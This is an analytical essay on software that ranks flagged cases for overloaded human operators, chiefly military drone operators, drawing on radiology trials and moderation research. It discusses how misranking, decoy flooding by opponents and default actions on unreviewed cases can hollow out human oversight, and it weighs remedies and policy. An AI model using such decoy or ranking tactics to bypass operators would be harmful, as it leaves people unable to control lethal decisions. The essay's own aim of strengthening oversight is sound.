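When 2% of all objects are hostile, about one low-ranked case in 440 is hostile. When 30% are hostile, the same software gives a low rank to more of them, and one low-ranked case in 22 is hostile. Ignoring a low-ranked case is then 20 times as likely to mean missing a hostile object.

Manipulation is harder to allow for because an opponent chooses the inputs. Suppose that of 1,000 objects scored at 0.01, ten are hostile, as the score implies. If an opponent then disguises 90 more hostile objects so that they also score 0.01, 100 of the 1,090 objects are hostile, or about 9%. An operator cannot predict this increase from past records.

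### What wrong labels do to waiting times

In *Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction*, Mitzenmacher (2019) calculated how much longer jobs wait when a scheduler knows only their predicted types. The price of misprediction is the average wait with predictions divided by the average wait with perfect information.

For a large batch of short and long cases, taking the predicted short ones first gives a price of at most

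1 + (e ÷ 2) × (√(long review time ÷ short review time) − 1),

where e is the share of short cases labelled long plus the share of long cases labelled short. If long reviews take 90 seconds and short ones 10, the limit is simply 1 + e. With 10% of each type mislabelled, the average wait is at most 20% longer than with perfect labels.

When cases keep arriving, even very rough predictions of review time help. In Mitzenmacher's main example, each prediction is a random draw from an exponential distribution whose mean is the true review time, so a case that takes 40 seconds has a 39% chance of being predicted to take less than 20. The table gives the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review, in multiples of the mean review time.

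| Utilisation | Shortest first, times known | Shortest first, times predicted | First-in-first-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 18.5 | 29.1 | 100 |

At a utilisation of 0.9, these poor predictions still provide about 80% of the benefit of perfect ones. To sort the queue, the software only has to put most pairs of cases in the right order. In a simulation in Chen and Dong's *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021), a model that explained just 3% of the variation in service times more than halved the average queue.

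These averages hide what happens to the cases that the software ranks wrongly. In a queue with fixed ranks where the server finishes each job before starting another, the mean wait for a class is

W ÷ ((1 − load ahead) × (1 − load ahead − own load)).

Here W is the average time an arriving case waits for the current review to end, and a class's load is the share of the operator's time spent reviewing its cases. Mitzenmacher shows that the formula still holds when cases are grouped by predicted class, as long as the loads are calculated for those groups.

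With W at 36 seconds, the formula gives the waits in the earlier example of starvation: 90 seconds for the two-thirds of cases that were high-ranked and 900 for the rest. Now suppose the software gives a low rank to 10% of the urgent cases and a high rank to 20% of the routine ones, which leaves the two classes the same size. The average wait for an urgent case becomes

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 900 = 171 seconds,

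nearly twice as long as before. Almost all of the increase falls on the one urgent case in ten that waits 15 minutes.

Chen and Dong find a similar asymmetry when software sorts cases into two priority classes by length. Wrongly giving a short case low priority does more harm than wrongly giving a long case high priority, because nearly all the waiting in a busy system happens in the low-priority class. When in doubt, the software should therefore give a case high priority. This works only up to a point, because putting nearly every case in the high-priority class no longer saves much time.

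### Correcting the ranking for known errors

If the software's past errors are on record, the ranking can account for them. The generalised cμ rule, when used with predicted classes, gives every case labelled harmless the low cost rate of a harmless case, although some are dangerous. Lee and colleagues replace that rate with an average over the true classes of the cases given that label.

Let pₖ be the share of all cases that truly belong to class k, and qₖₗ the chance that such a case gets label l. The share of class k among cases with label l is

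sₖₗ = pₖ × qₖₗ ÷ (sum of pⱼ × qⱼₗ over all classes j).

The corrected priority is

priority of label l = μₗ × (sum of sₖₗ × cₖ over all classes k),

where cₖ is the cost rate of class k at the age of the oldest case with that label, and μₗ is 1 divided by the mean review time for the label. The reviewer takes the oldest case from the label with the highest priority.

Lee and colleagues illustrate their theory with an example of two classes of posts, which also shows how the correction works. Suppose 30% of posts are harmless and take half a minute to review, and 70% are harmful and take one minute. For each minute a post waits, its cost rate rises by 1 unit if it is harmless and by 10 if it is harmful. The software labels 10% of the harmful posts harmless and makes no other mistakes.

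| Label | Share truly harmful | Mean review time | Priority per minute of age, uncorrected | Priority per minute of age, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 19% | 0.59 min | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Harmful | 100% | 1 min | 10 | 10 |

Without the correction, a post labelled harmless must wait about six minutes to reach the same priority as one labelled harmful that has waited one minute. The correction reduces this to 2.2 minutes. Harmful posts mislabelled as harmless still wait longer than they should, but the extra delay is much smaller.

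They tested the rule in a simulated moderation queue built from real online comments. The comments fell into ten classes, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of five demographic groups. The classifier was right 88% of the time overall but only 55% in its worst class. A rule that knew every comment's true class had the lowest cost, and the correction closed about 30% of the gap between the uncorrected rule's cost and that minimum. The corrected rule also did better than a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, whose cost ranged from 8 with the best of 672 settings to more than 60 with the worst tenth.

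The same work gives evidence that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it orders a queue. Lee and colleagues trained 500 versions of the classifier and calculated the lowest queueing cost achievable with each. Among versions with an accuracy of 80% to 85%, this cost varied by up to 15% to 20%, and some less accurate versions had lower costs than more accurate ones.

This kind of correction applies to groups of cases, so it can only partly repair an error in a single case. Suppose past reviews show that 10% of objects reported at 0.99 are harmless. The value of an answer about case B then becomes 0.1 × 60 = 6 instead of 0.6, which moves B from last place to third. Its true value is 30, but the correction can't recover that because nothing distinguishes B from the other cases reported at 0.99.

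Wrongly labelled cases may also take longer to review. In *When AI Is Not Enough*, Cai and Zychlinski model radiologists who need extra time to overturn an incorrect AI diagnosis. They attribute the delay to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial judgement. Their rule ranks the suspected-positive and suspected-negative queues partly by the benefit of correcting the errors in each. Strong anchoring can reverse which queue should come first. They find that in extreme cases the department might do better without AI triage.

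An operator can also respond to an error found during a review. Cho and colleagues modeled a radiologist who learns a scan's true urgency partway through reading it and may then set it aside for another scan. They proved that a simple threshold rule is optimal when all reviews take the same amount of time.

Suppose each review takes a minute, and the true urgency is clear halfway through. A minute of delay counts as 10 units of harm for an urgent case and 1 for a routine one. With one other case waiting, the operator finds that the current case is routine. Finishing it would delay the other by half a minute, while setting it aside would delay it by a minute if the other proves urgent. Setting it aside does less expected harm if the waiting case has more than an 11% chance of being urgent. This assumes the operator can resume the case later without losing time.

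### Measured effects in radiology

Hospitals have measured what happens when software puts suspicious scans at the top of a radiologist's worklist, but no comparable measurements seem to exist for drone operators.

The largest test is a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and similar services. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted radiologists to X-rays it classified as abnormal so that they could report them at once. On the other days, radiologists saw the software's findings when they opened an X-ray, but the software did not change the reading order.

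| Median time from X-ray | Usual order | AI order |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Only the change in reporting time was statistically significant. The software saved 13 hours at one step of a process that takes more than six weeks, and the other queues stayed the same. In an earlier and smaller trial, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT scan if necessary. That cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

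How much time flagging saves also depends on how long cases would wait without it. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compares how long head scans waited for a radiologist to open them, with and without a software flag for a possible brain bleed. For outpatients, the median wait was 35 minutes for flagged scans and 326 minutes for the rest. In the emergency department, it was 14 and 16 minutes, and the difference was not significant. Radiologists there were already opening scans quickly, so the software could save little time.

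A prospective study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found no benefit from AI triage software. The study covered nearly 10,000 head scans, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it, according to Enesco in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*.

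Other studies have found large gains, especially where the usual wait was long. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* describes a study where radiologists read scans with an unexpected blood clot in the lung after a median of 91 minutes instead of several days. It also cites an emergency setting where the time to report brain bleeds fell only from 75 minutes to 69. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* cites a drop in the time to report critical chest X-rays from 56 minutes to 11.

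Some gains come from more than the order of the cases. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, the radiologists reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, with AI-drafted reports to work from. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical cases, and from 826 to 88 for normal ones.

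Reordering alone could not have produced this result, because moving critical cases forward pushes normal ones back. Normal cases also sped up, so much of the gain must have come from faster reporting. The median time per report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. The order probably explains why critical cases finished sooner than normal ones in the AI session, though the study cannot separate the two effects precisely.

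Patients whose disease the software misses are the hospital equivalent of a case B reported at 0.01. The head-scan software detected 88% of brain bleeds, so about one in eight stayed among the unflagged scans. In the English trial, Woznitza and colleagues compared the time to diagnosis for the 558 patients who proved to have lung cancer:

| AI finding | Radiologist's finding | Patients | Median time to diagnosis |
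|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

These figures combine days with and without AI ordering, so they do not show how the ordering affected patients the software missed. They do suggest that a human check can limit the harm from an AI error. When the radiologist saw an abnormality that the software had missed, diagnosis took 12 days longer than when both saw it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, whereas a low-ranked case in a drone operator's queue may expire before the operator sees it.

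### Learning only from reviewed cases

Software can improve its priority estimates by comparing them with operators' answers, but it gets answers only for the cases operators review, which are mostly the ones it ranked high.

When the software overestimates its accuracy on some type of case, the error lasts much longer than an underestimate would. An underestimate leads the software to send those cases to the operator, whose answers correct it. After an overestimate, the software stops sending the cases, so it gets no answers that could correct the error.

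A short run of luck can start this. Suppose the software is right on only 60% of cases of a certain type, and the operator reviews three of them. There is a 22% chance that the software was right on all three. If it estimates its accuracy from those three cases alone, it will arrive at 100% and never refer such a case to the operator again.

The solution that Saketos and colleagues propose is to use a pessimistic estimate. For each level of confidence, their software finds the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. It refers a case if

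(1 − pessimistic accuracy) × cost of an error > cost of a review + cost of the added congestion.

The pessimistic accuracy is the lowest value q for which

n × kl(observed accuracy, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where n is the number of completed reviews, T is the total number of cases expected, and kl measures how surprising the observed accuracy would be if the true accuracy were q. If every answer so far was right, kl is simply −log q. With 100,000 cases expected, the pessimistic accuracy is 1% after three correct answers, 76% after 50 and 97% after 500.

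Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a review carries a penalty of 0.25, and there is no congestion. The software refers every case of this type until its pessimistic accuracy estimate reaches 75%, which takes 49 correct answers in a row. This takes a lot of an operator's time, but it prevents a lucky start from ending the reviews after only three cases. When the queue is long, the congestion penalty rises and the software refers fewer cases.

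Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, with simulated experts who were always right. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the true accuracy at every confidence level. On the medical questions, where the confidence score was misleading, software that trusted the score had 20 to 65 times the regret of a somewhat less cautious version of their method. On the mathematics questions, trusting the score generally did about as well as the original method. The less cautious version had the lowest regret in all six main tests, so too much caution also increased regret.

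Their method decides which cases to refer, not which waiting case comes next. Software could apply the same idea to a ranking by using the highest plausible value of an answer instead of its best estimate. Types of case with few reviews would then move up the queue until the operator had seen enough of them.

Reviewing a few low-ranked cases at random is a simpler safeguard. If 20% of the cases of a supposedly harmless type are hostile and the operator checks 20 of them, the chance of finding no hostile object is about 1%. Random checks would also help estimate how often each label is wrong, which the corrected cμ rule requires. Lee and colleagues warn that estimates based mainly on the cases people chose to review may be biased.

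### Opponents who shape the queue

A military opponent has a strong incentive to create cases that mislead the software, a problem that hospital triage doesn't face. Lee and colleagues leave coordinated flooding of a moderation queue unsolved, because their rule relies on stable arrival and error rates.

An opponent can do damage just by causing more flagged cases, even if the operator identifies every decoy correctly. In the simple queue model, an increase of about 29% in cases raises utilisation from 0.7 to 0.9 and nearly quadruples the mean wait. Many genuine cases could expire during that wait.

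A predictable ordering rule makes decoys more effective. If the operator always takes the highest threat score first, decoys that look dangerous use up the most time. If the software ranks cases by value, it puts uncertain cases first, so ambiguous decoys use up the most time. An opponent could also try to make a real threat look so ordinary that it ranks last.

Limits on each type of case offer some protection. Lykouris and Weng's admission rule accepts fewer posts of a type as more of that type wait, so a flood of one type cannot fill the whole queue. But a genuine threat of the same type as the decoys would also be less likely to be admitted.

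Another defence is to make the order partly random. Mitzenmacher notes that shuffling the jobs is the best policy if the scheduler knows nothing about them and an adversary can arrange them in the worst possible order. Similarly, in game-theoretic research on computer-security alerts, a defender who cannot investigate every alert varies which types come first, so an attacker cannot rely on any one type going unexamined.

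Suppose an opponent will send one hostile vehicle, either a truck that would cause a loss of 100 or a car that would cause a loss of 50. The operator has time to check only the trucks or only the cars before all the cases expire, and the system ignores whatever the operator does not check. If the operator always checks trucks, the opponent sends a car and the loss is 50. If the operator instead chooses at random, checking trucks with probability two-thirds and cars otherwise, a hostile truck gets through one time in three and a hostile car two times in three. The expected loss is then about 33 whichever the opponent sends. This holds even if the opponent knows the odds, as long as it cannot predict the individual choices.

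Random checks can make cases miss their deadlines. In the five-case example, randomly choosing E at the start would make both C and A late. The software could instead make random checks only when the schedule has time to spare, as it does after C, A and D. However, a flood of decoys would use up that spare time, so the operator may need to reserve a fixed share of reviews for random checks even when the queue is long.

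## Who decides when the machine sets the order

If software ranks the cases it could not settle and the operator runs out of time, no person ever sees the lowest-ranked ones. A critic could argue that the ranking hands those decisions back to the machine:

1. An overloaded operator never reaches some of the flagged cases.
2. The system takes the default action on every case the operator does not reach.
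3. The priority score determines which cases those are.
4. The score comes from the same model whose doubt caused the referral.
5. So the model has decided the very cases it was too unsure to decide.

Suppose 100 cases arrive each hour and each review takes 45 seconds. The operator can review 80, so the other 20 get the default action. An official could truthfully say that the system referred all 100 cases to a person, although nobody looked at 20 of them.

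Each premise is true of some queues and false of others, so the conclusion depends on how the system works.

### When cases go unanswered

If the operator can answer every case before its deadline, the order affects only how long each one waits, and a person still decides them all. But having enough time on average does not guarantee this, because several cases may arrive close together. In the simple queue model, with 40-second reviews in order of arrival, these shares of cases wait longer than two or ten minutes:

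| Utilisation | Wait of more than 2 minutes | Wait of more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 20% |

If every case expired after two minutes, an operator who was busy only half the time would still reach one case in nine too late. With ten-minute deadlines, that operator would miss almost none. The actual share of missed cases would be somewhat lower in both situations, because expired cases leave the queue and shorten the wait for the rest.

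The default action determines what happens to an unanswered case. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes two common arrangements for weapons. With a human in the loop, the operator must approve before the weapon attacks an object that the software labels a target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it.

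Their calculations give the operator the same responsibility for the outcome under both arrangements, but they leave out time and assume the operator decides about every object. With a queue, the two arrangements differ greatly. If the software labels 100 objects as targets and the operator reaches 20, a system with a human in the loop attacks at most 20 objects, while a system with a human on the loop attacks at least 80 that nobody has checked.

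Holding fire is also a decision with consequences, since a hostile vehicle may reach a checkpoint. But if commanders have ruled that the system never attacks without approval, people chose that action and the model did not. The model's influence therefore depends on both the default and the order:

| | The model's score sets the order | Cases come up in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The default follows the model's estimate | The model determines which cases expire and what happens to them | The model determines what happens to the cases that expire |
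| People fix the default in advance | The model determines which cases expire | The model determines neither |

In the five-case example, the default follows the model's estimate, so that estimate would still determine the action on every expired case if the queue switched to order of arrival. Anyone who wants to prevent this has to change the default as well as the order.

### What goes into the score

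A good score uses more than the classifier's probability. Deadlines can come from an object's track, review times from past records, and the losses partly from a map of what is nearby. A radar may measure a vehicle's speed and distance accurately even when the classifier cannot reliably determine whether the vehicle is hostile.

The five cases show how much these other ingredients can matter. Suppose the software ignores the probabilities and uses only the losses from a miss (M) and a false alarm (F). Whatever the probability, a perfect answer can be worth at most

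M × F ÷ (M + F).

This gives 50 for A, 40 for D, 30 for B, 25 for E and 16.7 for C. With these values as rewards, the best schedule is C, A, D and then B, the same as when the software used the probabilities. The classifier's uncertainty doesn't affect which case the operator leaves out.

In a larger queue, the classifier's probability would often determine the order. If two similar vehicles are equally far from the same checkpoint, only that probability separates them. The losses may depend on the classifier too. A map can show that an object is 200 metres from a hospital, but the harm it could do there depends on whether it is a truck or a bicycle, and the software may be unable to distinguish the two.

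### Being unsure and knowing it

Uncertainty about an object does not make the ranking unreliable, even when the score depends mainly on the classifier. A well-calibrated model that gives an object even odds cannot settle the case, but it estimates the uncertainty correctly, which is what ranking cases by the value of an answer requires.

The decision to flag a case already relies on the model's uncertainty. A critic who accepts that use cannot entirely reject using uncertainty to order the flagged cases. Ranking is more demanding than flagging, though, because the software must distinguish degrees of uncertainty rather than just separate uncertain cases from clear ones.

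The argument is stronger when the software flags an object because it is unfamiliar, since developers then have no past cases to check the model's confidence against.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. One of the flawed assumptions listed in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is that automated systems will hand control to a person in unusual situations. These systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand over control. A queue ranking that depends on the same self-assessment has the same weakness.

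### Order of arrival also decides

When an overloaded operator takes cases in order of arrival, some still expire before the operator can decide them. Which ones expire depends on when they arrived, which has little to do with where a human answer would help.

Suppose the operator has time for 20 of 100 cases. Twenty of the cases are worth 25 each to answer, and the other 80 are worth 5 each. Answering in order of arrival gives an expected total of 180 if that order is unrelated to value, and so does a ranking based on scores that are pure noise. A perfect ranking raises the total to 500. A ranking does worse on average than order of arrival only if it tends to put low-value cases first, and in the worst case the total falls to 100.

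Order of arrival has the advantage of spreading missed cases across all types, since every type in this example has about a one-in-five chance of review. A faulty ranking can leave the same type unanswered every time. EDPS raises a similar concern about checking only a sample of automated decisions, because people outside the sample may suffer unnoticed errors, especially if the system works badly for their group.

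Under either rule, people chose the system and the number of drones. A commander who knows that about 20 cases an hour will expire, and who approved the ranking and the default action, has made a general decision that the software carries out. This is a weaker form of human control than judging each case. If nobody estimated how many cases would expire or considered what would happen to them, the critic is right that no person decided those cases.

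### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer offer a way to measure how much the operator contributes. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on what happens. An operator can be formally accountable for every attack but have little influence on any of them.

Their measure of causal responsibility is

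uncertainty about the outcome given all the automation's variables ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome.

The automation's variables include its sensor readings, its analysis of them and the action it selected. The measure is 0 if these variables fully determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits. If one of two outcomes has probability p, the entropy is

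−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits if one outcome has a 90% chance, and 0 if the outcome is certain.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon whose software labels each object and whose operator always makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator made the best possible use of the software's label and independent information. The operator's share depended on the sensitivity of the operator and the software, meaning how well each could tell targets from other objects. When the software's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. When their sensitivities were equal, the share was 40% to 60% if both were high and 60% to 80% if both were low.

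The operator's share could be larger if the operator and the software's designers have different values. In one comparison, where the software was three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share was below 10% when their thresholds for attacking were similar and 40% to 50% when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. An operator who cares much more than the designers did about avoiding mistaken attacks will follow the software's label less often.

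Their model has no queue, but an invented example shows how adding one would change the result. Suppose the machine calls half the objects hostile and half harmless. The operator reaches a random 20% of cases and decides them, also calling half hostile and half harmless, independently of the machine's calls. In the other 80%, the machine's call determines the outcome.

Half of all outcomes are then "hostile", so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The machine's call alone predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, because it determines the outcome in the 80% of cases the operator never reaches and matches the operator's answer in half of the rest. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 0.47.

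If the machine also chose which cases the operator would see, that choice is another of the machine's variables. Someone who knows that choice has no uncertainty about 80% of the cases and 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the others, an average of 0.20 bits, so the operator's share falls to 0.20. The earlier figure was higher because it included uncertainty about whether the operator saw a case at all, which the operator did not control.

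The definition counts all the automation's variables, so the correct share for a machine-set order is 0.20. If the operator freely chose the same cases from an open queue, the choice would count as the operator's and the share would be 0.47, even though every outcome would be the same.

Both figures are too high, because two good judges seldom give independent answers. Suppose that half of all objects are hostile, that the machine and the operator are each right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree in 82% of cases. If the operator decided every case without seeing the machine's call, their share would be 0.68. If the machine chose a random 20% of cases for the operator to review, that share would fall to 0.14.

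These examples select cases at random, but a ranking is meant to select them well. Suppose the operator would always agree with the machine in 80 of 100 cases, while in the other 20 the operator's answer is independent of the machine's call. The operator has time for 20 reviews. A random selection includes about four of the 20 doubtful cases, so the share is 0.04. If the machine recognises the doubtful cases and puts them first, the share is 0.20. Letting the machine set the order therefore gives the operator five times as much influence as a random order would, provided the machine can recognise where the operator would disagree.

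The measure captures an operator's influence rather than the quality of their judgement, so an operator who tossed a coin for every answer would also score 0.20 in the original illustration. It also gives equal weight to trivial and grave cases. Under order of arrival, some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the timing of arrivals, which neither the operator nor the machine controls, so the measure would overstate the operator's influence. Its assumptions also fail in an overloaded queue, because Douer and Meyer treat the system's behaviour as stable over time and leave decision time and the limits of human capacity for later work.

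### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to have a second model score the cases, preferably one with different training data or a different sensor. Suppose each model gives a low score to 10% of hostile objects and a high score to 20% of harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated and the queue uses the higher score, only 1% of hostile objects rank low, but 36% of harmless ones rank high, which makes the top of the queue more crowded. If both models learned from the same pictures, they will share many errors and the benefit will be smaller.

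Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases gives low-ranked cases a chance of reaching a person. With 100 cases an hour and time for 80, the operator could review the top 72 and eight chosen at random from the other 28. Each of those 28 would have a 29% chance of review, including the eight ranked 73rd to 80th, which would otherwise have been certain to be reviewed.

EDPS points out that reviewers usually check a sample of decisions afterward, when the harm may already have happened. Reviewing random cases in a live queue avoids this problem because the operator answers before the default action occurs. EDPS also recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. In a queue, that would make the sample depend on the model's score again, so at least part of the sample should be chosen regardless of score.

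Commanders could set the losses used in the score, so that the ranking reflects their priorities instead of a programmer's. If D was near a field hospital and they doubled the losses for objects there, the value of a perfect answer about D would rise from 24 to 48, and D would move ahead of B. But doubling the losses would not correct an error in the model's probability. If a wrong probability gave a case a value of 0.6, doubling the losses would raise it only to 1.2. Requiring the operator to see every object near the hospital would avoid this problem, but the operator would have to review many harmless passers-by.

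A visible queue lets the operator catch wrong rankings, but EDPS warns against interfaces that give operators too much information. A visible queue also does not guarantee that the operator will make the decision. EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This may show that the system was usually right, but it may also show that officers seldom made up their own minds. If drone operators took the top case just as often, the software would still be setting the order in practice.

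A log of cases the operator never reached would record each one's score, deadline, default action and, where possible, what the object turned out to be. An object that drove away may never be identified. The log cannot help anyone whose case has already expired, and someone has to find time to read it. But a commander could learn from it that 20 cases an hour were expiring and that most were of one type, which a record of the operator's answers would not show.

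A log could also change who gets blamed. EDPS argues that after a missed alert, investigators should ask why the system allowed an "unmanaged alert burden", not only why the operator failed to act. It cites the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.

None of these remedies gives the operator more time. To bring utilisation down to 0.7 in the example, the system would have to send the operator 56 cases an hour instead of 100. Commanders could fly fewer drones or add operators. They could also have the software flag fewer cases, but this might only hide the problem, because the cases it stopped flagging would not appear in a log of unreached cases.

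### What American policy requires

The main American policy text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People who authorise or operate such weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

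The phrase about human judgement has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

The directive's definitions depend on who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and attack targets without further intervention. If a system takes no action on cases the operator hasn't reached, an operator has selected every target it attacks, so it seems to fit the first definition, although software determined which objects the operator considered. If the system attacks by default in the cases the operator hasn't reached, it acts as an autonomous weapon in those cases,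 however many others the operator answers.

Ranking software could also fall outside definitions that focus on the weapon. Just Security notes that autonomy may come to be less in a single weapon than in the network around it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Software that orders an operator's queue would be part of that chain.

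On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Arizona senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also concerned about the "compressed" timetable.

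In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. A defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. In Douer and Meyer's terms, this assigns role responsibility but does not give operators any causal influence over a case that expired before they saw it.

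A Senate committee's draft defence bill from June 2026 is more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its requirements include adequate monitoring data for controllers, a way for them to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. A log of cases the operator never reached would fit these provisions well, particularly if "target selection" included the choice of which objects to show the operator.

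The Pentagon is also planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes near-term milestones concerning its commander, legal authorities and careers in robotics. The memo's mission statement calls for unmanned forces that can grow quickly. If the number of drones grows faster than the number of operators, more cases will expire unless the software flags a smaller share of what it processes.

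### Whether oversight changes the outcome

The EDPS sets a more demanding standard than the American directive. It counts oversight as effective only if human involvement improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Its paper does not interpret the law, and it deals mainly with decisions about individuals in areas such as welfare and credit.

The paper adopts four conditions for oversight from earlier research: operators need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. An operator who never sees a case can't judge the system's decision or intervene, so oversight of that case fails regardless of the operator's skill or authority.

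Some of the paper's other recommendations would lengthen the queue. One is the four-eyes principle, under which two people check each important decision. Suppose two operators divide the cases between them and each has a utilisation of 0.6. If both had to review every case, each operator's utilisation would double to 1.2, and at least a sixth of the cases would miss a review. The second check would therefore have to be limited to the most serious cases, which again requires some way to identify them.

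Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that reaching more cases would solve the problem. Of the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule good advice, as American judges have often done by rejecting recommendations to release defendants. There are exceptions, such as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

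This evidence weakens the ranking argument's assumption that a case is handled better once a person reaches it. An operator who accepts whatever the software suggests adds little except delay. One who often overrules it wrongly makes the outcome worse, as the operator in the five-case example would if the answer about A were binding.

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the people who operate it. A queue can easily create this appearance. If a person answers some of the cases, the system as a whole is not "solely" automated, even though no person decides the cases that expire.

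He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

For a drone queue, the evidence could include the share of cases that expire at the heaviest expected load, and whether the operators' answers are better than the default action. Public review would be harder to arrange for a military system than for the courts and welfare agencies Green has in mind, because if a defence ministry published the load at which its operators begin to miss cases, an opponent would know how many decoys to send.
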